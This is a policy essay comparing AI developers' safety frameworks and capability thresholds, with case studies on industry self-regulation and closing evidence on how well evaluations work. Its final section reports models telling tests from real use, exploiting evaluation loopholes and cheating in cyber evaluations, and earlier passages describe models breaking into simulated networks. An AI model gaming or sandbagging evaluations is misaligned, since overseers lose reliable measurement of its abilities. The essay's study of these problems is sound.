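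The paper starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To assess AI's contribution, it relies on tests in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. No model released before 2026 had completed the whole attack. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

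The calculation gives about $68 billion a year in additional harm if the public has access to a model at Mythos Preview's level. The paper compares this with the threshold for a catastrophic incident in California's law, which is $1 billion in damage. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

These numbers are very uncertain. The researchers chose the values for release conditions themselves and fitted the division among kinds of attack to the $500 billion total. About 73% of the additional harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. It also compares an annual total with a legal limit for a single incident, and thousands of small frauds can together cost $1 billion without any one being a catastrophe. Some of these problems don't change the conclusion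 about public access. Even if defenders offset all the harm from common crime, about $18 billion would remain.

The proposed minimum, which does not depend on the dollar figures, would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack in at least some attempts, using a fixed testing setup and 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). Fixing the number of tokens matters because models kept improving as testers allowed them more, so a developer could otherwise avoid the requirement by allowing fewer.

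The paper proposes applying the rule only when the lower bound of a confidence interval is above zero, so that one lucky run cannot decide the matter. But with the method it specifies, a single success puts the lower bound above zero, however many attempts failed. Requiring, say, two successes or a lower bound above 1% would work better.

The paper concludes that a common cyber minimum is workable at roughly the level of OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold. It finds no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so it sees no basis yet for a shared rule at that level.

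The same formula applies to biology, with casualties in place of dollars, but the paper does not produce a number. An attacker has to get through a sequence of stages, from planning to delivery, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose that a model raises the chance of getting through the planning from 20% to 80%, while the practical work still succeeds only once in a thousand tries. The overall chance quadruples from 0.02% to 0.08%. That is still small, and whether it is acceptable depends on how many people try and how many people a successful attack would kill.

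Existing tests mostly cover the stages where information is the main obstacle. The paper finds no agreed way to test how much AI helps with the later stages, where practical skill and physical obstacles matter more, so it leaves the number of attempts and the harm per success blank. The companies' wording is most similar in the field with the least evidence for setting a common number.

**Automated AI research.** Faster research could worsen several dangers at once, so the paper proposes measuring overall AI progress rather than estimating harm. This would mean establishing the normal trend and checking whether a model breaks it. The paper reports that a minimum of this kind already covers the language of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is possible because all three companies care about the speed of research, though they differ on how much acceleration is too much.

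### One model under three frameworks

Suppose that a developer has built a model with the following abilities and plans to offer it to the public:

- It gives a science graduate substantially more help in making a known biological weapon than the tools of 2021 could, but the practical obstacles remain difficult.
- It completes the 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, but cannot break into the best-defended systems on its own.
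- It makes the developer's own research slightly faster.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model would reach High in biology. It would probably reach High in cybersecurity as well, since OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 that rating and GPT-5.5 had the same result on the network attack. OpenAI would need safeguards against both dangers before release.

Under Anthropic's policy, the model would probably cross the lower biological threshold, and Anthropic would apply its existing protections. Its success on the network attack would not trigger anything in the policy, even if it had succeeded in all ten attempts.

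Google DeepMind's thresholds are harder to apply from this description. In biology, suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Without AI, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the model raises this to 3 in 1,000. The additional expected harm is 10 × 0.002 × 10,000, or 200 deaths a year. If only two groups try, it is 40. The framework does not specify how many expected deaths count as "severe scale", and no test of the model could reveal how many groups will try. The threshold refers to "reference scenarios", so Google DeepMind presumably fixes some of these assumptions before testing, but another company with different assumptions could apply the same threshold and reach the opposite conclusion.

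The same model therefore crosses two thresholds at OpenAI, one at Anthropic, and none, one or two at Google DeepMind. All three companies would probably add some safeguards anyway, but only OpenAI's framework would clearly require them for both dangers.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

A similar comparison arose in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and limited some uses to vetted customers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same network attack, but no cyber rule in Anthropic's policy applied to it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the two cases as a sign of what can happen when a threshold is missing. Yet Anthropic had also kept Mythos from the public, so it restricted its model at least as much as OpenAI did, even without a threshold.

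The question arose at a higher level when OpenAI rated its next major model, Astra, as Critical. OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and experts' work with the model. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led work, Astra took control of a computer by getting its well-protected browser to open a web page, and it combined several operating system flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

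At this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypted saved versions of the model and required a new alignment evaluation before internal use, in addition to the monitoring and pauses it had announced in August. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

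OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A UK AI Security Institute report of 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, supported both ratings. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an outside body's conclusion was consistent with the developer's, which is rare for a capability threshold.

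Rivals' frameworks would probably not have required the same response:

- **Anthropic's** policy contains no cyber rule that Astra could have triggered. Its threshold for misaligned systems might have applied to a model in wide internal use, but that threshold concerns sabotage by the model and calls for different evidence.
- **Google DeepMind's** single cyber level would probably have applied, since Astra's abilities go well beyond what OpenAI calls High. But the framework does not distinguish a model like Astra from one that has only just crossed that level.
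- **Meta** would have had to stop development if Astra uniquely enabled one of its catastrophic scenarios and mitigation failed. The answer could change as soon as another company released a comparable model.
- **Microsoft** would have had to rate the model on its four-level scale and choose mitigations and a deployment plan accordingly. Its rating could have matched OpenAI's, but a shared word such as "critical" would not by itself make the required safeguards the same.

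Most of these companies would very likely have restricted access to a model as capable as Astra, whatever their frameworks required. The frameworks differ more in what they require before release. OpenAI's required it to protect and monitor the model during development, but a rival could have followed its own published cyber rules without taking the same steps.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research

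The second decision concerned how fast AI is improving. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Anthropic's threshold applies if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, and it must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would bring the equivalent of an 81-fold increase.

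METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days before the filing, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. The estimate supports Anthropic's decision but doesn't measure quite the same thing, since Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

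Anthropic found the threshold difficult to write. In April 2026 it clarified that the doubling referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were only keeping progress from slowing.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its thresholds in different places. A model is High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A company whose rate of progress had doubled might well have reached High, but it would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up. An expected acceleration would not meet the speed-up test either,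 because the new pace must already have lasted several months.

Google DeepMind has a threshold for AI progress that accelerates substantially beyond historical rates but gives no number, though a doubling would plausibly count. Microsoft includes AI research in its advanced autonomy category. Meta has no separate threshold for automated research, so finding a doubling there would not by itself have required Meta to do anything.

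The consequences differ too. Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not require the company to stop development. Its plans at this level include ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and public Risk Reports with outside review. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when every competitor at this level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. OpenAI's Critical level is harder to reach but carries a stricter requirement, because the company must then have adequate safeguards to continue development at all.

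### Evidence that would show agreement in substance

Differences in wording may matter little. Developers' safety staff know one another's work, and two teams might make the same decision about a model even if one framework refers to "novices" and the other to expected harm. The cautious decisions about Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are a small sign of this. But Anthropic does not think anyone can yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it warns that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

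The most direct evidence would come from asking several developers to classify the same models. Each developer would apply its own framework without seeing the others' answers, state which thresholds each model had crossed, and list the safeguards it would require. The useful cases would be close to a threshold, because even companies with very different frameworks can agree that a weak chatbot is safe. If five companies put nearly all of the close cases on the same side of the threshold, the differences in their wording would be mostly stylistic.

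Companies will not readily hand unreleased models to competitors. They could instead classify written descriptions like the one above, with full test results attached, or a government institute could run the tests and publish what each framework implies. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have already attempted the same 32-step attack, but the results are comparable only if the testers give each model the same number of attempts, tools and token budget.

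Developers that agree on a threshold may still respond differently when a model reaches it. Two developers might both promise "robust" safeguards while one blocks far more dangerous requests than the other. To compare them, an auditor would need information that companies seldom publish, such as how often attackers get past misuse filters, how often identity checks approve the wrong people, and how well the company protects its model weights. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says its proposed cyber test can be verified now, but no existing body has the power both to demand this information from every developer and to enforce a shared minimum.

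## When agreement among competing firms is evidence that a practice is adequate

Agreement among firms is evidence that a practice is adequate only if firms are more likely to adopt an adequate practice than an inadequate one. If they would have adopted it either way, its popularity gives no indication of whether it works. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

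*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the practice is adequate, divided by its probability if the practice is inadequate. A ratio above 1 favours adequacy, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

### Nine frameworks out of twelve

In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company adopts thresholds with probability 0.8 if they are an adequate practice and 0.4 if they are not. Each adoption then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, and each omission has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. If all twelve companies made up their own minds, the ratios multiply:

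2⁹ × (1/3)³ = 512/27 ≈ 19

Someone who was 50% confident beforehand that thresholds were adequate would now be 95% confident. A sceptic who started at 10% would reach about 68%.

Now suppose that one leading company decided for itself to adopt thresholds and the other eight adopters copied it without checking. They would have copied a bad choice just as readily, so the nine adoptions count as one. The ratio falls to 2/27, or about 0.07, and the same count becomes evidence against thresholds, because three of the four independent decisions were to leave them out. At least five of the nine adoptions would have to be independent to outweigh those three omissions.

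The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions. The last column gives the confidence of someone who started at 50%.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent choices | 19 | 95% |
| The first three developers chose independently, six copied them, and three declined independently | 0.30 | 23% |
| One leader, eight copies, three independent omissions | 0.07 | 7% |
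| One leader, eight copies, and three omissions for unrelated reasons | 2 | 67% |
| Twelve independent choices, but with adoption probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.36 | 26% |
| Adoption equally likely either way | 1 | 50% |

In the fifth row, companies adopt even an inadequate practice 70% of the time, so we would expect about eight adopters out of twelve if the practice is inadequate and about eleven if it is adequate. Nine adopters is closer to the number expected for an inadequate practice, even though it is a large majority.

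The model is crude. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they surely differ between a company with a large testing team and one without. The model also treats every omission as a judgement that thresholds don't work. That is doubtful for Cohere, which was thinking mainly of its customers and may never have considered the question. Adequacy is also a matter of degree, but the model counts companies with very different thresholds equally as adopters.

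The count also leaves out the six Seoul signatories that METR lists as having no framework. Treating those six as independent refusals would cut the ratio from 19 to 0.03. That is probably too harsh, since a company may not have got round to writing one, but leaving them out makes agreement look more complete than it is.

Although its numbers are invented, the model shows that agreement counts in favour of a practice only if firms judge it independently, give something up to adopt it, find out when it fails, and are free to do otherwise.

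### Independent judgement

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a jury judge independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. That likelihood approaches certainty as the jury grows. For example, if each of eleven members is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. When each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less reliable. If each of the eleven is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 8% of the time.

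Condorcet's jurors vote for what seems true, but frontier developers adopt what seems good for the company. Twelve companies could judge a practice independently and all adopt it because it looks good to customers. Under Condorcet's theorem, their agreement would then be evidence that the practice looks good to customers, not that it is adequate.

Copying undermines the theorem even when everyone wants the right answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen among perfectly rational people. In its simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private clue that is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see what earlier people did but not their clues.

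The first person follows her clue. If the second person's clue points the same way, he makes the same choice. If it points the other way, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even if her own clue is unfavourable, because their two decisions outweigh it. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her decision and faces the same choice she did. Everyone after him adopts too. This is an informational cascade, and once it starts, further adoptions add no evidence.

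Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. Even if the clues are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than 0.1%. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the formula in the paper implies that about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice. A majority vote of eleven independent jurors with equally reliable clues would be wrong only 8% of the time. Adding more jurors would reduce that error further, but a cascade doesn't become more accurate as more people join it.

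The cascade model only partly fits frontier developers. Three companies left out thresholds after the original three developers had adopted them, which could not happen in a complete cascade. Developers can also read one another's reasons and some of one another's test results. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that when people can see earlier clues as well as earlier decisions, a long enough run of contrary clues will correct a mistake. The model best fits a smaller company that had no testing team of its own and needed a framework in time for the Paris summit.

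A cascade should also be unstable, because it rests on so little information that a small piece of news can reverse it. Several developers weakened their commitments to pause at about the same time, which would be unsurprising if those commitments resulted from a cascade. But competition explains the change at least as well, and the dates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

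### Cost, feedback and freedom to dissent

Partial adoption of an expensive practice can be much better evidence that it is adequate than unanimous adoption of a cheap one, because firms are likely to adopt a cheap and respectable practice whether or not it works. Suppose a company adopts such a practice with probability 0.99 if it is adequate and 0.97 if it is not. Even if all twelve companies adopt it independently, the likelihood ratio in favor of adequacy is only about 1.3. Suppose instead that a company adopts an expensive practice with probability 0.5 if it is adequate and 0.2 if it is not. If the companies again decide independently, and seven adopt it and five do not, the ratio is about 58.

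A firm's spending on a practice is evidence that it is adequate only if the firm would not spend the money without believing it worked. Firms might also spend heavily on a practice for publicity or legal protection, and that spending would be weak evidence about safety.

Firms cannot favour adequate practices without feedback that shows which ones are adequate. Frequent, visible failures provide that feedback. When failures are rare, firms can learn only if near misses or realistic tests provide it instead. Firms also have to care about the failures. A factory's owners will notice an explosion that destroys the building sooner than a slow leak that harms people downstream.

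A firm that is free to dissent can either refuse a practice or do more than its rivals. If a law, an insurer or a trade association punishes refusal, adoption shows only that the firm wanted to avoid the punishment. If rivals have agreed to limit their precautions, the common level may be well below what any of them could manage. Two cases from the car industry show how that can happen.

### Carmakers and pollution controls

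In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing equipment to control air pollution, according to the federal district court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The government had encouraged the companies to work together on the problem, but it believed they had done so to slow progress.

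TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes the main example, a $5 to $10 device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. The carmakers fitted it to all their cars starting with the 1963 models. The Justice Department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had falsely said new exhaust controls were technologically impossible for the 1966 models, and that the carmakers introduced them only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

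If these allegations were true, the carmakers' common timetable reflected their agreement and was not evidence of how soon they could have cut pollution. But the government never proved the allegations. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment, the companies denied wrongdoing, and both sides settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that the parties accept without a trial. In later private lawsuits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The case illustrates how rivals could produce a misleading agreement, but it is weaker evidence that these companies did so.

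The European diesel case is stronger, because the companies admitted their part. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A car that uses more fluid can clean more thoroughly, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) describes how Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and the distance between refills from June 2009 to October 2014, and exchanged information on how much fluid their cars would use on average. The Commission objected that this could limit competition to clean exhaust better than the law required.

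The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million (EU Reporter, *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. PBS's *EU fines German car makers 1 billion over emission collusion* reports that this was the first time the Commission had fined companies for colluding to hold back a technology. Margrethe Vestager, who led EU competition policy, said the companies had the technology to cut emissions beyond the legal limits but avoided competing over it.

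Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that the Commission did not determine whether the companies had met or exceeded the EU's emission standards. All three could therefore have complied with those standards, followed the same practice and still offered less protection than they could. Someone who inferred from their similar designs that engineers had found the right tank size would have been misled.

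An agreement also does not always determine what a firm does. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group maintained that it had consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes, and that the Commission had recognised this. If so, the companies' discussions were a poor guide to what BMW built.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, a US chemical industry programme, allows a rare comparison between firms that adopted a shared code and firms that did not. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion had turned against the whole industry, and companies could do little about it individually. The association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices,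 on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

The codes resembled safety frameworks in some ways. They required companies to have certain procedures but set no level of performance. A member had to reduce waste continually, for example, but could decide by how much and by what method. Companies assessed their own progress and sent a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for poor performance.

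King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme led its members to pollute less. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories had to file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these firms took part in the programme, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

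The programme's members were dirtier than comparable firms when it began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that it helped them improve. In two of their models, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Anyone who looked only at the members would have seen companies with a shared code getting cleaner, and might well have credited the code for the improvement.

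King and Lenox also explain how a common standard can hide bad performance. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could tell from the differences which were making little effort. A shared code acts as a "smoke screen" by making them look alike. It also works as a kind of insurance, since after an accident a company can say it was following commonly accepted practice. A company that wants the code for that reason gains from joining whether or not the code works, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

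Members did seem to benefit in this way. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry. This harm grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had formed its programme.

Later research found mixed effects. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used statistical methods designed to correct for firms choosing whether to join. It estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside the programme. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the same researchers, estimated that members' plants had 2.99 fewer serious accidents per 100 plants each year than they would have had otherwise, a fall of 69%.

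The percentage makes the accident result look more certain than it is. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, and the benefit appears only after adjusting for differences between the two groups. The benefit is significant at the 10% level but not at the stricter 5% level, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

Still, the contrast fits the conditions well. Accidents are visible and cost the company money in damage, liability and insurance. Managers can prevent many of them by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. The same companies had signed up to both goals through the same programme, so no one could have predicted from their agreement which goal they would achieve.

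### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the result a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the fact that a serious accident at one plant could threaten all the companies. According to a description published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's federal regulator, the companies gave INPO authority to press individual members to change.

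Besides publishing standards, the institute evaluates every US plant once every two years, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains, and competitors lend one another staff. For example, an engineering manager from the power company Exelon spent a week advising the operators of a plant owned by Entergy. Between inspections, INPO collects data on components, plant performance and incidents. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how managers can compare their reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. If a review reveals a large enough gap, INPO formally records it as an area for improvement.

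This gives operators the feedback that chemical companies lacked. Most reactors never have a serious accident, so operators would learn little from counting accidents, but experienced reviewers can spot bad procedures and small faults long before any accident. Operators also have strong reasons to take the reviews seriously. In *Why is INPO far more effective than*, Devanney argues that federal law made the plants in effect one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney is a partisan critic of the NRC, but King and Lenox also point to outside pressure. They report that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

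INPO does badly on the other conditions. Its members apply standards they developed together, so they do not judge independently, and a company can hardly leave. Every plant's acceptance of the standards is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The evidence comes from what reviewers find at the plants. A group of firms can manage safety well even when their agreement alone proves little.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every US plant is a member, so members can't be compared with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemical companies, and federal regulation could account for some of the improvement. King and Lenox list other advantages that the nuclear industry had over the chemical industry, including fewer firms and less competition. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill,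 its co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that programmes that work have pressure from governments or campaigners and impartial checks on compliance. Frontier developers are under growing pressure from governments, and the signatories of the September 2026 Joint Commitment have promised outside auditors, but they don't yet have anything like INPO's regular inspections by people who run similar systems elsewhere.

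### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Competition law affects both how much rivals may cooperate on safety and how much their agreement proves. The car cases show roughly where the limits are. In its letter on the diesel case, the European Commission's competition department explained why it would not pursue several other forms of cooperation among the same companies:

- They had standardised the filler neck for AdBlue, which let drivers use any bottle or pump and did not seem to make the cleaning less effective.
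- They had set joint minimum quality requirements for some parts, which each company remained free to exceed.
- They had chosen to develop one type of system together, but each could still develop and sell others.
- They had discussed a common position on future laws, which is acceptable as long as companies do not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market.

The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision. Its reasoning is consistent with the US settlement. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) prohibited the carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution controls, but allowed lawful joint research. The companies could submit joint statements to regulators but could not agree to withhold their individual ones. The stricter original decree had barred them from sharing confidential emission technology and from conspiring to present regulators with a united front,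 according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

By analogy, frontier developers would probably face fairly low legal risk if they agreed on a common test for cyber capabilities or a minimum level of security for model weights that any of them could exceed. The risk would be much higher if they agreed that none of them would offer stronger safeguards than the rest. The law firm Ashurst notes in *The car emission cleaning cartel* that EU law can permit rivals to cooperate on sustainability, but not as a cover for a cartel.

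A joint pause is harder to classify. If developers agreed to hold back their models until safeguards were ready, they would be limiting what they sold, which competition authorities normally oppose. Their purpose would be the opposite of the carmakers', because they would be delaying the dangerous product rather than the protection against it. Neither car case settles whether that purpose would be a sufficient defence. A government order to pause would avoid much of the difficulty, because the companies would not be deciding among themselves.

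Antitrust law also makes self-regulation harder. King and Lenox conclude that voluntary codes are hard to maintain without sanctions, but they note that antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can penalise members that ignore a collective agreement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for sanctions. In 1969, Chrysler warned that the government's antitrust lawsuit would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

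Even so, the limits help outsiders interpret companies' agreement. When companies are free to exceed a shared minimum, each company's choice about whether to do so is informative. If some of the twelve developers do more, outsiders can compare the results. They couldn't do this if the companies had agreed on a maximum, because the companies would all look the same.

### The conditions applied to the frameworks

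The table rates each of METR's nine elements on the four conditions and gives the number of frameworks that contain it. The ratings are rough judgements. The dissent ratings are based on how many companies left the element out, since this is the best available sign that they felt able to omit it.

| Element | Independent judgement | Cost of adopting | Feedback on failure | Freedom to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
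| Deployment mitigations (12) | Fair: developers used safeguards before frameworks existed | Low for basic filters, higher for strict ones | Good for everyday misuse, poor for catastrophes | Unclear: nobody left it out |
| Accountability (12) | Fair: most large companies have some internal review | Low, unless outsiders do the checking | Poor | Unclear: nobody left it out |
| Update policy (12) | Weak | Almost none | Poor | Unclear: nobody left it out |
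| Weight security (11) | Fair: much of it comes from ordinary cybersecurity | Low for the basics, high for protection against states | Fair: companies detect some intrusions | One company left it out |
| Capability thresholds (9) | Weak: the idea came from METR and the first frameworks | Low until a model approaches one | Poor: nobody can observe where severe harm would begin | Three left it out |
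| Conditions for halting deployment (9) | Weak | Low until they apply, then high | Poor | Three left it out |
| Evaluation frequency (9) | Weak | Moderate | Fair: a late test can show what an earlier one missed | Three left it out |
| Conditions for halting development (8) | Weak | Low until they apply, then very high | Poor | Four left it out |
| Full capability elicitation (7) | Weak to fair: METR and government institutes recommend it | Fairly high | Fair: other testers can find abilities that the developer missed | Five left it out |

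Agreement on how to secure model weights is the most informative, because companies had their own reasons to protect valuable files and sometimes find out when a defence fails. But it is much stronger evidence for the basic measures than for any claim to stop the most capable state hackers, whose thefts might go unnoticed.

Agreement on full capability elicitation is the next strongest evidence, even though it is the rarest element, because a company has little reason to promise it for show. Seven companies adopting it is more persuasive than twelve promising to update a document.

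Capability thresholds do badly on three of the four conditions. Three companies left them out, which suggests that developers were free to dissent, but that freedom adds little to the evidence when most of the companies that agree have no good way to discover a mistake. The case for thresholds therefore has to rest on something other than the number of companies that have them, though this is not evidence that they are a bad idea.

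Halting conditions are more promising than their ratings suggest. Writing one takes little effort, but stopping work once a model triggers it is expensive, so a developer that stops probably believes the danger is real. OpenAI's pause of some internal work in August 2026 is therefore better evidence of its judgement than the corresponding sentence in its framework. If several developers independently stopped work at a similar level of capability and published the test results that led them to do so, their agreement would support that threshold far more than nine similar documents do.

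## Whether the shared practices reduce risk

Researchers have measured benefits from some of the shared practices, but nobody has shown that any of them makes a catastrophe less likely. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues concluded that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, partly because developers change and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions. The full report of February 2026 warns that, given this uncertainty, policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

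In the table, "shown to help" means that a test or real event showed a benefit from the practice, and "shown to fail" means that one showed the practice falling short of what developers need from it. Most practices work better for some purposes than others, so they appear in more than one column.

| Practice | Shown to help | Shown to fail | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Finding dangerous abilities before release | Finding the upper limit of a model's abilities | Whether acting on the results prevents severe harm |
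| Deployment mitigations | Slowing down expert attackers, on the best-defended systems | Stopping determined experts, and protecting models with open weights | How many real attackers give up |
| Weight security | Basic measures, judging by ordinary cybersecurity | No clear case | Whether the strictest measures would stop a state's hackers |
| Governance review | Outside testers find flaws before release | One outdated decision, at a government institute | Whether internal review leads to safer decisions |

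### Capability evaluations

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, so both OpenAI's framework and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treat a test result as only a lower bound on that ability.

Testers can miss a model's ability by chance alone. If a model completes a task one time in ten, a tester who tries ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no success (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), while an attacker who tries a hundred times will almost certainly succeed at least once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually made ten attempts per task in the tests summarised in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covered two years of testing on more than 30 systems.

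The same tests show that evaluations can find abilities that matter. In one study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with models would have. AISI also carried out some model-written protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring.

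Results like these have changed what developers do. In 2025 Google DeepMind strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The frameworks rely on evaluations to prompt such changes, but we can't tell from the changes how much harm the extra safeguards prevented.

Evaluations are much worse at showing how far an ability extends than at showing that it exists, because a test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, the software that gives the model instructions and tools, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the improved setup needed only about 13% as many tokens as an ordinary one. The model itself had not changed, so a developer who stopped at the first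 setup would have underestimated it. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising a test's limit on computing power also changes the measured ability and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

Models can also behave differently because they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating makes a score hard to interpret because the model may get credit for a skill it never used, and the tester still does not know whether it could have done the task properly.

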